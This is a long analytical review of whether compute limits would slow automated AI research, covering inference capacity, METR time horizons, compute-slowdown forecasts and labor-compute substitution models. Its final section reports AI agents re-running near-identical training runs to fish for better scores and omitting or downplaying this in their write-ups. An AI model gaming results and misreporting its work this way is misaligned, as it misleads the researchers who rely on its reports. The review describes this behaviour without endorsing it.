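But Dean's calculation covers only memory bandwidth. If the model used all 10 trillion parameters for every token, each token would take about 2 × 10^13 FLOP, and 69 million tokens a second would take 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s. That is 1.7 times the rated 8-bit speed of the 400,000 H100e in the forecast. The chips could reach that speed only with 4-bit arithmetic at nearly full speed, or with a model like Kimi, which uses about 3% of its parameters for each token. The 300,000 copies are therefore close to the hardware's limit, even before counting the computation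 needed for reading.

The number of copies also differs from the number of human-equivalent workers. Running day and night at 230 tokens a second, 300,000 copies would write 6 trillion tokens a day. Under the task-based conversion, that is the work of 0.75 to 7.5 million people, or 2.5 to 25 people per copy.

### What moves the number

The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than its computing power. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, based this figure on a workload with 262,000 tokens of stored context per request, which favors chips with a lot of fast memory. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on the study, says that one GB300 can handle eight times as much of this work as an H200, its Hopper-generation predecessor.

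Growth will probably slow, because that was an unusually large step. Li expects Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, to improve on the GB300 by a factor of only 2.2. The estimates are calculated rather than measured on chips in use. When Epoch AI checked the calculation against Kimi K3, a GB300 produced about half as many tokens as predicted.

Other tests give quite different ratios between the same chips. On the Artificial Analysis benchmark, a GB300 could run 57.5 agents at once and an H200 only 1.4, a 41-fold difference, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. An estimate of how many agents a lab could run can be wrong by a factor of five just because the lab's workload differs from the test's.

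The cost of a given level of ability has fallen even faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold each year. In January 2025, getting 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a slower fall, of 5- to 10-fold a year.

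Some of this fall in prices comes from cheaper chips, which wouldn't help a lab with a fixed stock. If performance per dollar rises by 49% a year, the remaining gain is about ninefold a year on Roodman and Bye's figure and three- to sevenfold on Gundlach and colleagues'. After a year, a lab could then run that many times as many workers of the same ability on the same chips. But prices include profit as well as costs. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and suggest that companies may briefly charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, part of that early fall is shrinking profit, which doesn't let a chip run more workers.

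The first automated researchers are likely to need a lot of computing power by the standards of their time, since labs usually reach a new level of ability with large models that reason at length. The number of workers that a given set of chips can run is roughly inversely proportional to both the computation per token and the number of tokens per task. A model that has five times as many active parameters and uses ten times as many tokens per task would cut the number of workers 50-fold, from Epoch AI's figure of 7 million to 140,000.

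In Li's figures, the number of agents a chip can run depends heavily on the model. If a GB300 can run 57.5 DeepSeek agents, then 1.9 billion DeepSeek agents would need about 33 million GB300s. The same chips could run only 30 to 60 million Claude Fable 5 agents, or about one or two per chip. Li inferred some of the frontier models' figures from the price of an agent-hour, so profit margins may account for part of this difference.

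AI research would also have to share the chips with paying customers. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to generate tokens from a model of fixed size is growing 3.4-fold a year, while the available measures of demand are growing about tenfold. In early 2026, AI providers were processing around 5 billion tokens a second, most of them probably input. If they generated one token for every 25 input tokens, they were generating about 190 million a second, roughly a thirtieth of what the Blackwell chips could generate with inputs of that length. At those growth rates, demand would reach capacity in a little over three years.

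Demand could also catch up with supply much sooner. Epoch AI calculated that if all the software engineers who use AI every day used it as heavily as staff at Meta do, or as some Apple engineers are allowed to, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The higher figure is two thirds of what the Blackwell chips can generate with medium inputs, and demand growing tenfold a year would pass supply in less than five months. With the longest inputs, the higher figure is already eight times what the chips can generate.

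These are loose measures of demand, because they mix large models with small ones and count a lot of rereading that takes little computing. But they suggest that a lab's automated researchers won't have many idle chips to use. Every chip that runs an automated researcher could serve a paying customer instead, and the price of chips will rise if demand outgrows supply. The labs' own staff are adding to the demand. Epoch AI found that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. At that pace it would rise about 4,000-fold in a year, so the pace can't last long.

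### Why a headcount overstates research

All the token-based conversions assume that the AI can do the work. Seven million digital workers could do as much as 7 million people only on tasks that GPT-5 could complete, and adding copies would not make up for a skill the model lacked. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026, none of the six models Epoch AI tried on its own staff's tasks met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, two of the most capable models available. Stewart likewise reports, based on the InnovationEval test, that AI cannot yet automate AI research.

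METR's tasks also hardly test research taste. The number of tokens a model needs to fix a program is weak evidence of how many it would need to find a better way to train models, or of whether it would succeed at all. Failed attempts use tokens too, and a person may have to spend time finding out that they failed.

Even a model with all the necessary skills would have trouble using millions of copies well. Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, argues that progress could be held back by how well the copies can divide up research, coordinate it and put the results back together, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. A standard formula from computing shows how severe this could be. If a share s of a project has to be done in sequence and N workers can split the rest perfectly, the project finishes

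1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

times as fast as it would with one worker. If a tenth of the work is sequential, 100 workers make the project 9.2 times as fast, and a million workers make it only 10 times as fast.

Faster copies help with the sequential part too. In the same example, a million copies that each work 20 times as fast as a person would finish the project 200 times as fast as one person would. This is the best reason for a lab to accept fewer copies in exchange for speed, and Dean expects labs to do more of that from 2028, as extra copies add less and less. But thinking faster doesn't make a training run finish sooner, so the gain would be smaller in research that must wait for experiments.

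The formula applies to a single project, but a lab can run many at once. A million copies of a model could work on thousands of projects, though they might all choose similar ones, since they would share the same training and probably the same blind spots. But Epoch AI points out that AI workers could pick up missing skills much faster than people if they can learn on the job and share what they learn. An improved model could also replace every copy at once, whereas a human lab has to train each new researcher separately, which can take years.

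## How much would slower compute growth delay automated AI research?

A lab can't run any automated researchers until it has trained a model that can do the work. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) calculates how much later AI abilities would arrive if compute growth slowed. It measures ability by METR's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that a model completes at a given success rate.

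### From compute to time horizon

In their model, the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and F is some smooth function. Efficiency improves through experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is how fast efficiency rises, and E is experiment compute. λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. The equation leaves out researchers because Whitfill and colleagues assume that a lab always has more ideas than its chips can test.

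Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If experiment compute grows steadily, efficiency settles at the rate that keeps this fraction constant:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

If efficiency grew faster than that, ideas would get harder to find more quickly than the lab could add experiments, and growth would fall back. Now suppose that training compute and experiment compute both grow as fast as the lab's total research compute. The two equations then combine into one:

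growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, so γ must have been roughly constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

These are continuous growth rates, so halving fivefold annual growth gives about 2.2-fold growth, because two years at 2.2 multiply compute by five.

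### The test and the forecast

If γ is constant, plotting horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for models that share the same methods. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 are good test cases because each family comes in several sizes with nearly the same training methods. Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores and fitted a single slope to 30 data points. After they let each combination of family and benchmark start at its own level, the slope explained 91% of the remaining variation.

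The points bent downward slightly at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest model with too little text for its size. Correcting for this with the Chinchilla formula raised the figure to 95%. The corrected slope was 0.454, so ten times as much training compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8.

The researchers don't consider this decisive, because it covers only two families and some of the bend remained. It also can't test the efficiency equation, because it compares models made with the same methods.

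The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections from September 2025, which imply that its compute will keep growing at close to its old pace until about 2028 and then grow more slowly. Models would then complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, one-month tasks would arrive seven years later than on the old trend. This delay is longer because the tasks a model can complete 80% of the time are always shorter than those it can complete half the time, so more of the progress towards one-month tasks happens after compute growth has slowed.

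A four-year delay would require a severe slowdown in compute growth. If reaching automated AI research from 2028 would have taken one or two years on the old trend and takes five or six on the slower one, growth must have fallen to between a fifth and a third of its former rate. OpenAI's later purchase commitments suggest that its compute growth may not slow that much.

When the researchers allowed γ to shrink as compute grows, the projected delays got longer. The delay in reaching 50% reliability on one-week tasks rose from two years to seven.

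### What METR has measured since

METR measures the length of most of its tasks by paying skilled professionals to attempt them and averaging the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to a model's success rate at each task length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228. The 89-day doubling time for models since 2024 comes from this larger test. The doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023, and the long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, or about seven months.

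A time horizon that doubles every 89 days is hard to reconcile with the compute model. If γ is 0.454 and λ/β is about 0.95, an estimate for OpenAI, fivefold annual growth in compute doubles the time horizon every 178 days, close to METR's long-run figure. Doubling it every 89 days would require compute to grow about 25-fold a year, far faster than OpenAI's has.

Some of the acceleration may be temporary, because it came while labs were scaling up reinforcement learning from the small base that Ord described. Reinforcement learning can't keep growing that fast once it takes up a large share of total compute.

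Some of it may also be measurement error. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, but Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's range for it runs from 5 hours to 66. If GPT-5's 3.6 hours in August 2025 had doubled every 196 days, the best horizon in February would have been about 7 hours, also within that range. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

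The growth rate of time horizons seems more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to include uncertainty in how long tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at one doubling every 89 days, that error shifts a forecast by only three and a half months.

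Some doublings of the time horizon may also be easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI, while above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A long-run average that includes the easier range could overstate how much the same growth in compute will lengthen time horizons from here. But the easier range doesn't explain the latest results, which are all above 30 minutes. METR's estimates rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 12 hours a year later, doubling every 102 days.

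On the 89-day trend, AI will be able to do one-month tasks two years earlier than the 2025 forecast predicts even with no slowdown in compute growth. Naam cites Benjamin Todd's estimate, based on Anthropic's internal benchmark index, that the best AI models can already do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If Todd is right, AI can nearly do one-week tasks, and the version of the forecasting model that predicts a seven-year delay for them looks far too pessimistic.

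### From fivefold growth to 2.5-fold

Suppose research compute grows fivefold a year until the end of 2027 and 2.5-fold a year after that, because chips, power or money run short. Its continuous growth rate then falls by 43%, from 1.61 to 0.92 per year. Under the proportional model, each doubling of the horizon would take 1.76 times as long, or 156 days instead of 89.

The table shows how much later each horizon would arrive than under the old trend. It starts from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026 and counts a month of work as 167 hours.

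| Doubling time before 2028 | Doubling time from 2028 | Delay to one-month tasks | Delay to one-year tasks | Delay to ten-year tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 156 days | None | None | 6 months |
| 131 days | 230 days | None | 7 months | 18 months |
| 196 days | 344 days | 1 month | 19 months | 35 months |

At METR's latest rate, models would be able to handle both one-month and one-year tasks before compute growth slowed. If progress instead returns to the long-run trend and automating AI research requires handling one-year tasks, the slowdown would delay it by more than a year and a half. Faster progress shortens the delay because fewer doublings remain when compute growth slows, and each one takes less time.

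### Do better methods need more compute?

The proportional model assumes that efficiency gains slow as much as compute growth does. With the earlier figures of fivefold annual growth in compute and 3.2-fold in efficiency, effective compute grows by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year. If compute growth falls to 2.5-fold and efficiency keeps its old pace, the total falls to 0.9, and progress that would have taken a year takes 16 months. If efficiency slows in proportion, as the model assumes, the total falls to 0.68 and the same progress takes 21 months.

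*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that the two are linked. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which methods were responsible, Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the change of network design, they cut it by a factor of only 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the kind of network common in language models before 2017.

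The large gains appeared only at large scale. When the researchers compared LSTMs with Transformers, the design behind today's language models, the Transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold within the range of their experiments. Extrapolated to the compute of 2023, the switch to Transformers gave a 352-fold gain, and the Chinchilla correction another 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain the researchers could reconstruct.

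Measured efficiency could therefore rise because labs bought more compute, even in a year when nobody found a better method. Efficiency gains also depend on compute in Whitfill and colleagues' model, but there it is because labs use compute to run the experiments that lead to new methods. The two mechanisms are connected, because a method that helps only at large scale can look unimpressive in a small test, so a lab short of chips might discard a method as important as the Transformer.

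These results depend on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3, and the multiples are sensitive to small errors in the fitted slopes. The study stops in 2023, so it leaves out reinforcement learning and most of the recent work on training text. Leaving out the work on text matters because better text was the larger source of gains in Patel and Han's small training runs. A gain that shows up in small runs doesn't depend on the size of the final run, although labs may have needed many chips to discover it.

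Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, also found improvements that work at every scale. Together, these cut the compute needed for small models by up to a factor of 3.5, about a year's progress at the usual rate. They also point to DeepSeek-V3, which matched or beat Llama 3.1's largest model with about a tenth of the chip-hours, even though DeepSeek was under American export controls. But they class the Transformer and DeepSeek's "mixture of experts" design, which uses only part of the model for each token, as methods that need a lot of compute to be worthwhile.

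The most recent evidence against a tight link between compute growth and AI progress is the acceleration at Anthropic, which METR's researchers did not attribute to faster growth in training compute. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the researchers also saw no significant bottleneck in training or experiment compute for the next 12 months, though they were not confident. Naam, however, cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that attributes much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs.

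Efficiency probably depends on compute, but less than one for one. If compute growth fell from fivefold to 2.5-fold, a year's progress would therefore probably take between 16 and 21 months.

### Research that speeds itself up

Whitfill and colleagues deliberately exclude from their model a "software-only singularity", their term for an intelligence explosion that needs no extra chips. Experiment compute is the model's only input to better methods, so even a million automated researchers would not improve methods any faster. They consider the model accurate only until a software-only singularity starts, if one ever does.

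An appendix to the paper adds human researchers as a second input. It uses an estimate for OpenAI in which labor accounts for about two thirds of the research input and experiments for one third, and it assumes that staff numbers keep growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%, which hardly changes the forecast.

The delay would be much shorter if AI supplied the research labor. With the same numbers, a fall in compute growth from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year would have no effect if research labor grew about 6.7-fold a year. No lab can hire that fast, but the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, and models are also getting more capable. The calculation assumes that extra labor can make up for missing experiments, which is disputed.

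### Software tasks and research ability

Forecasts of time horizons apply to automated research only if long software tasks are a good test of research. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, and a computer can score most of them. The human times come from people new to the problem, who take longer than an employee who knows the code. METR therefore says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's eight-hour day.

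Naam puts the 80% horizon on real research tasks inside the labs at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, 33 and 41 times shorter than benchmark scores would suggest. But performance on these tasks is improving too. OpenAI estimates that from March to October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March, so the horizon at that level of reliability more than doubled in seven months, at least keeping up with METR's long-run trend.

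Success also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. An average horizon can rise quickly while agents remain unable to do some necessary part of the job.

Research taste may be one such part. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results, which include longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. More compute may improve these skills, but nobody has a curve relating them to compute, so any estimate of the delay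 to research taste is mostly guesswork.

Very long horizons are hard even to define. One of the original METR paper's main authors notes that most projects lasting months involve other people, while every task in the test is self-contained. A "three-year horizon" might mean that an AI could work for three years under a manager, or that it could do the whole job alone. The author adds that changing one parameter in the AI Futures Project's model, which sets how much easier or harder each successive doubling becomes, can move the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. That 22-year difference is much larger than any delay in the table.

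### Before or after the slowdown

Under the proportional model, the delay depends on how much progress is still needed when compute slows:

delay = remaining time on the old trend × (old growth rate ÷ new growth rate − 1)

If compute growth falls from fivefold to 2.5-fold, the delay is 76% of the time between the start of the slowdown and the date the model would otherwise have arrived. If the slowdown starts in January 2028, a model due in 2027 isn't delayed, one due in January 2029 arrives nine months late, and one due in January 2035 arrives more than five years late.

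A slowdown in compute growth would therefore delay only the later arrival dates in a forecast. If thezvi's odds for a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 are right, a slowdown in 2028 would change nothing in nearly half of the possible cases, but it could add years in cases where research taste or some other missing skill turns out to need far more compute. The average arrival date would move much more than the median.

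Slower compute growth also takes time to affect models. Whitfill and colleagues assume that new compute improves models immediately, but a lab needs months to install chips, run experiments and finish training. If deliveries slowed in January 2028, the slowdown would hardly affect the models released that spring. Starting the slowdown a year earlier would add about nine months to the delay for any ability still out of reach when the 2028 slowdown would have begun.

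## Would a fixed stock of chips hold automated researchers back?

A lab that has trained a model able to do AI research could run it as tens of thousands or millions of researchers on the chips it already has. Some forecasters expect such a workforce to improve AI methods so quickly that progress accelerates without new hardware. Others expect the new researchers to spend most of their time waiting for experiments. If a lab's chips can run a thousand experiments a week, the lab gets a thousand results a week whether it has a hundred researchers or a million.

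Better researchers could still get more out of each experiment. Suppose one experiment in ten now leads to a useful improvement. Researchers with perfect judgment would get ten times as many improvements from the same chips. If their experiments could also be a third of the size, they would get thirty times as many. The two sides disagree about how far gains like these can go before the supply of chips limits progress.

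### The substitution model

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function that has a "constant elasticity of substitution" (CES):

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace at which AI methods improve, K is experiment compute and L is research labor, all measured relative to today. The weight on compute is α, and ρ sets how easily labor can replace compute. At ρ = 1 the two are perfect substitutes. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), so more labor always helps, but doubling it less than doubles the pace. When ρ is negative, the two are complements, and no amount of labor can push the pace above a ceiling. Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is below 1 whenever ρ is negative.

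Tom Davidson works through an example in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) with compute fixed at today's level, α at 0.5 and ρ at −0.2. As labor grows, L^−0.2 shrinks toward zero, leaving only the compute term, and the pace approaches 0.5^−5, or 32. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would therefore speed up progress only about thirtyfold. The table shows the pace for other amounts of labor and other values of ρ.

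| Research labor | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4× | 2.8× | 3.2× |
| 100 times | 3.9× | 6.0× | 10× |
| 1,000 times | 4.9× | 10× | 32× |
| 1 million times | 5.6× | 24× | 1,000× |
| Unlimited | 5.7× | 32× | No ceiling |

Epoch AI argued for the stronger bottleneck in a post that Davidson quotes. It cited a 2014 estimate by the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval that σ is about 0.7 in American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI concluded that with complementarity this strong, a software-only acceleration would die out before efficiency had improved even tenfold. It acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate of the parameter for AI research.

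Davidson defines a software intelligence explosion as a gain of at least five orders of magnitude in effective training compute in less than a year, without more hardware. Better methods normally add 0.5 or 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, so they would have to improve at least eight to ten times as fast as usual. A ceiling of 5.7 on that speedup rules out an explosion. A ceiling of 32 allows one, but it would take nearly a thousand times today's research labor, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

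The weight on compute, α, also matters, although Davidson treats it as less important and fixes it at 0.5. If α were one third, the ceiling in the example would be 243 instead of 32, and if it were two thirds, the ceiling would be 7.6. A survey of OpenAI's researchers allows a very rough estimate of α. To keep their best coding agents for three months, they would give up a median of 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If those losses would hurt equally and ρ is close to zero, α is about 0.59. With that α and a ρ of −0.2, the ceiling is 14.

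### Why the bottleneck might be weaker

Davidson's most important technical argument is that research needs experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. When methods become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability with the same chips.

A skeptic can reply that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs. More efficient methods don't let a lab run more of these, because its best models improve along with its experiments. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than before, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. That is decent evidence that small experiments can replace large ones to some extent. But labs also hired many more researchers and ran many more small experiments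 during those years, and a lab with a fixed stock of chips could run more small experiments only if each one used less compute.

He is right that factory data are a poor guide here. They usually cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labor to capital, whereas automated research could change it a thousandfold. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of making workers smarter or faster at thinking. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that better researchers could speed up progress in a way that hiring more factory workers does not.

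Estimates of ρ also tend to be closer to zero over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because firms eventually find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could make such changes in days or weeks. That seems optimistic if testing a new way of working requires training runs that take weeks.

He also rejects the economists' values because of the ceilings they imply. Published estimates of ρ run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling on the speed-up between roughly 2 and 100. After talking to AI researchers about what unlimited labor could do, such as improving every part of the software and stopping bad experiments early, he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. This argument comes close to assuming its conclusion, because the two sides disagree about how high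 the ceiling is.

His last argument is that a lab needs only one way to improve AI without much compute. If large experiments become the bottleneck, researchers could work instead on training data or on the software that lets a model use tools. The CES formula doesn't account for this because it treats all research as one activity with one value of ρ.

Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, and puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40%. He thinks the value within that range makes little difference until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. The table doesn't quite support this, because with a thousand times today's labor, progress would be 32 times as fast at ρ = 0 but only 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2.

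### What the labs' own choices suggest

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ using data from AI labs instead of factories. They collected figures on staff, wages, compute and chip prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that a lab buys the cheapest mix of people and chips that will do its research. If wages then rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, the lab should use about σ% more compute per employee.

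Their first version gave a σ of 2.58, which would make labor and compute strong substitutes. A lab with a fixed stock of chips could then speed up its research without limit by adding AI researchers. The second version replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the lab can also run more experiments.

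An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and labs respond by using 100 times as much of it per employee. Compute per employee has risen by much more than its relative price has fallen, which gives a σ of 2. But suppose a frontier training run also becomes 1,000 times larger. A near-frontier experiment now costs 100 times as much relative to wages, and labs can run only a tenth as many per employee. The number of experiments per employee has fallen by much less than their relative price has risen, which gives a σ of 0.5.

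The data are too weak to settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. They also had no separate data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this assumption implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

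The first estimate is also less secure because it depends on the data and method used. It falls to 1.49 with only the data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating the price of compute. The second figure is just below 1, which would make labor and compute complements. Adding the size of training runs to the analysis also changed the result completely, which shouldn't have happened if compute alone were the right measure.

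The useful part of the study is its explanation for the disagreement, which depends on whether small experiments can substitute for large ones. The evidence on that is mixed. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from far smaller models, but some reinforcement learning methods that looked best in short runs fell behind in long ones, and most of the Transformer's advantage appeared only at large scale. Automated researchers might also become better than people at predicting large runs from small ones. If they could do so with experiments a tenth of the size people need, they could run ten times as many useful experiments on the same chips.

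More statistics on past spending are unlikely to resolve this, because no lab has ever kept its chips constant while its research workforce grew a hundredfold. Experiments could provide better evidence. A lab could randomly assign different compute budgets to similar research teams and compare what they achieve, or check how often methods discovered in small runs still help in large ones. Whitfill and Wu hope to run randomized trials of this kind. But testing a method at frontier scale takes a frontier lab's chips, so independent researchers can't run the most informative experiments.

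### When progress would keep speeding up

The CES formula gives the pace of progress with a certain workforce at one moment. To tell whether progress would keep accelerating, a model also has to include two effects of each improvement. Better methods let the same chips run more AI researchers, and they leave behind fewer easy ideas to find. Whitfill and Wu combine these in an equation much like the one behind the slowdown forecast:

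dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × F(K, L)^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency and F is the CES formula. β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ sets how much extra research effort helps. Once AI does the research, L grows in proportion to A, because methods that are twice as efficient let the same chips run twice as many researchers. Progress then accelerates without limit under these conditions:

| Labor and compute | Condition for runaway acceleration |
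|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ above 1) | λ > β |
| In between (σ = 1) | (1 − α)λ > β |
| Complements (σ below 1) | β < 0, so that ideas get easier to find |

Suppose λ is 1, β is 0.5, and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Each doubling then makes the next one 1.41 times as hard. If labor easily replaces compute, each doubling of efficiency doubles both the workforce and the research effort, so the next doubling takes only 0.71 times as long. The equation then gives infinitely many doublings within about 20 months, though physical limits would stop the process long before that. If σ is 1 and α is 0.5, research effort rises only 1.41-fold with each doubling, just enough to cancel the growing difficulty, and every doubling takes six months. If labor and compute are complements, research effort levels off near its ceiling, and each doubling eventually takes 1.41 times as long as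 the one before.

The last condition in the table is very unlikely to hold. If ideas got easier to find, human researchers alone would already have produced runaway progress. The other two cases depend on the ratio λ/β. The rough estimate for OpenAI is 0.95, just short of the 1 that the first case requires. If σ is 1 and α is 0.5, the relevant figure is half of 0.95. But Whitfill and Wu also cite earlier work suggesting, on imperfect and mixed evidence, that returns could be high enough for an explosion. The OpenAI estimate is too rough to exclude a true value of 1.2 or 0.7.

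Davidson's point about experiments needing less compute changes these conditions. If better methods reduce the compute needed for experiments as fast as they reduce the compute needed to run AI researchers, both inputs to F, and therefore F itself, grow in proportion to A. Then λ > β is enough for acceleration, whatever the value of σ. If only near-frontier experiments are useful, better methods don't increase their number, and the table's conditions still hold. Much of the argument about σ is therefore about which experiments are useful.

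A model with constant compute can also let researchers and experiments benefit at different rates. Suppose that doubling efficiency multiplies the output of experiments by 2^a and that of research labor by 2^b. With σ = 1, progress accelerates if

λ × [αa + (1 − α)b] > β

If λ/β is 0.95, α is 0.5, and a and b are both 1, progress falls just short of accelerating. If a is only 0.5 but b is 2, because better methods make the researchers smarter as well as more numerous, the left side is about 1.2 times the right, and progress accelerates. Nobody has measured b. A July 2026 note by Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, listed in METR's *Notes*, discusses a newer model of whether such feedback could sustain itself.

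### AI agents attempt research

In 2026 researchers began to test directly whether AI agents could do original AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a new way of training a language model after it has learned to predict text. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The two main models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the paper on that method. Each had 3,000 chip-hours for experiments and no internet access.

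Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain over a strong existing method, while Fable 5's method brought no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35%, but its method made training much slower and seems to have come from techniques Sol already knew. When the agents stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described some of these runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol didn't mention them at all.

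More chips would probably not have made these attempts succeed, since the agents were already wasting some of their runs. Newer models did better but still fell short of the human result, even though they had probably seen the paper during training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly reconstructing the human method. Fable 5.1 also tried to reconstruct it, but gave up after several failed experiments. Even when agents had the right idea, they had trouble making it work.

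Still, 3,000 chip-hours is a small budget. OpenAI's research chips provided that much every 12 seconds at the end of 2025. Epoch AI would learn more about the effect of compute by repeating the test with a tenth of the budget and again with ten times the budget. If the score hardly changed, skill would clearly be the limit.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set a less structured task. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, credits for experiments and full web access. The papers' original authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

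The agent did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. It had proposed directions much like the authors' own, then dismissed them after testing them on small hand-picked or artificial datasets. It gave up its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the authors later found, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. Both attempts ended with hours left and more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

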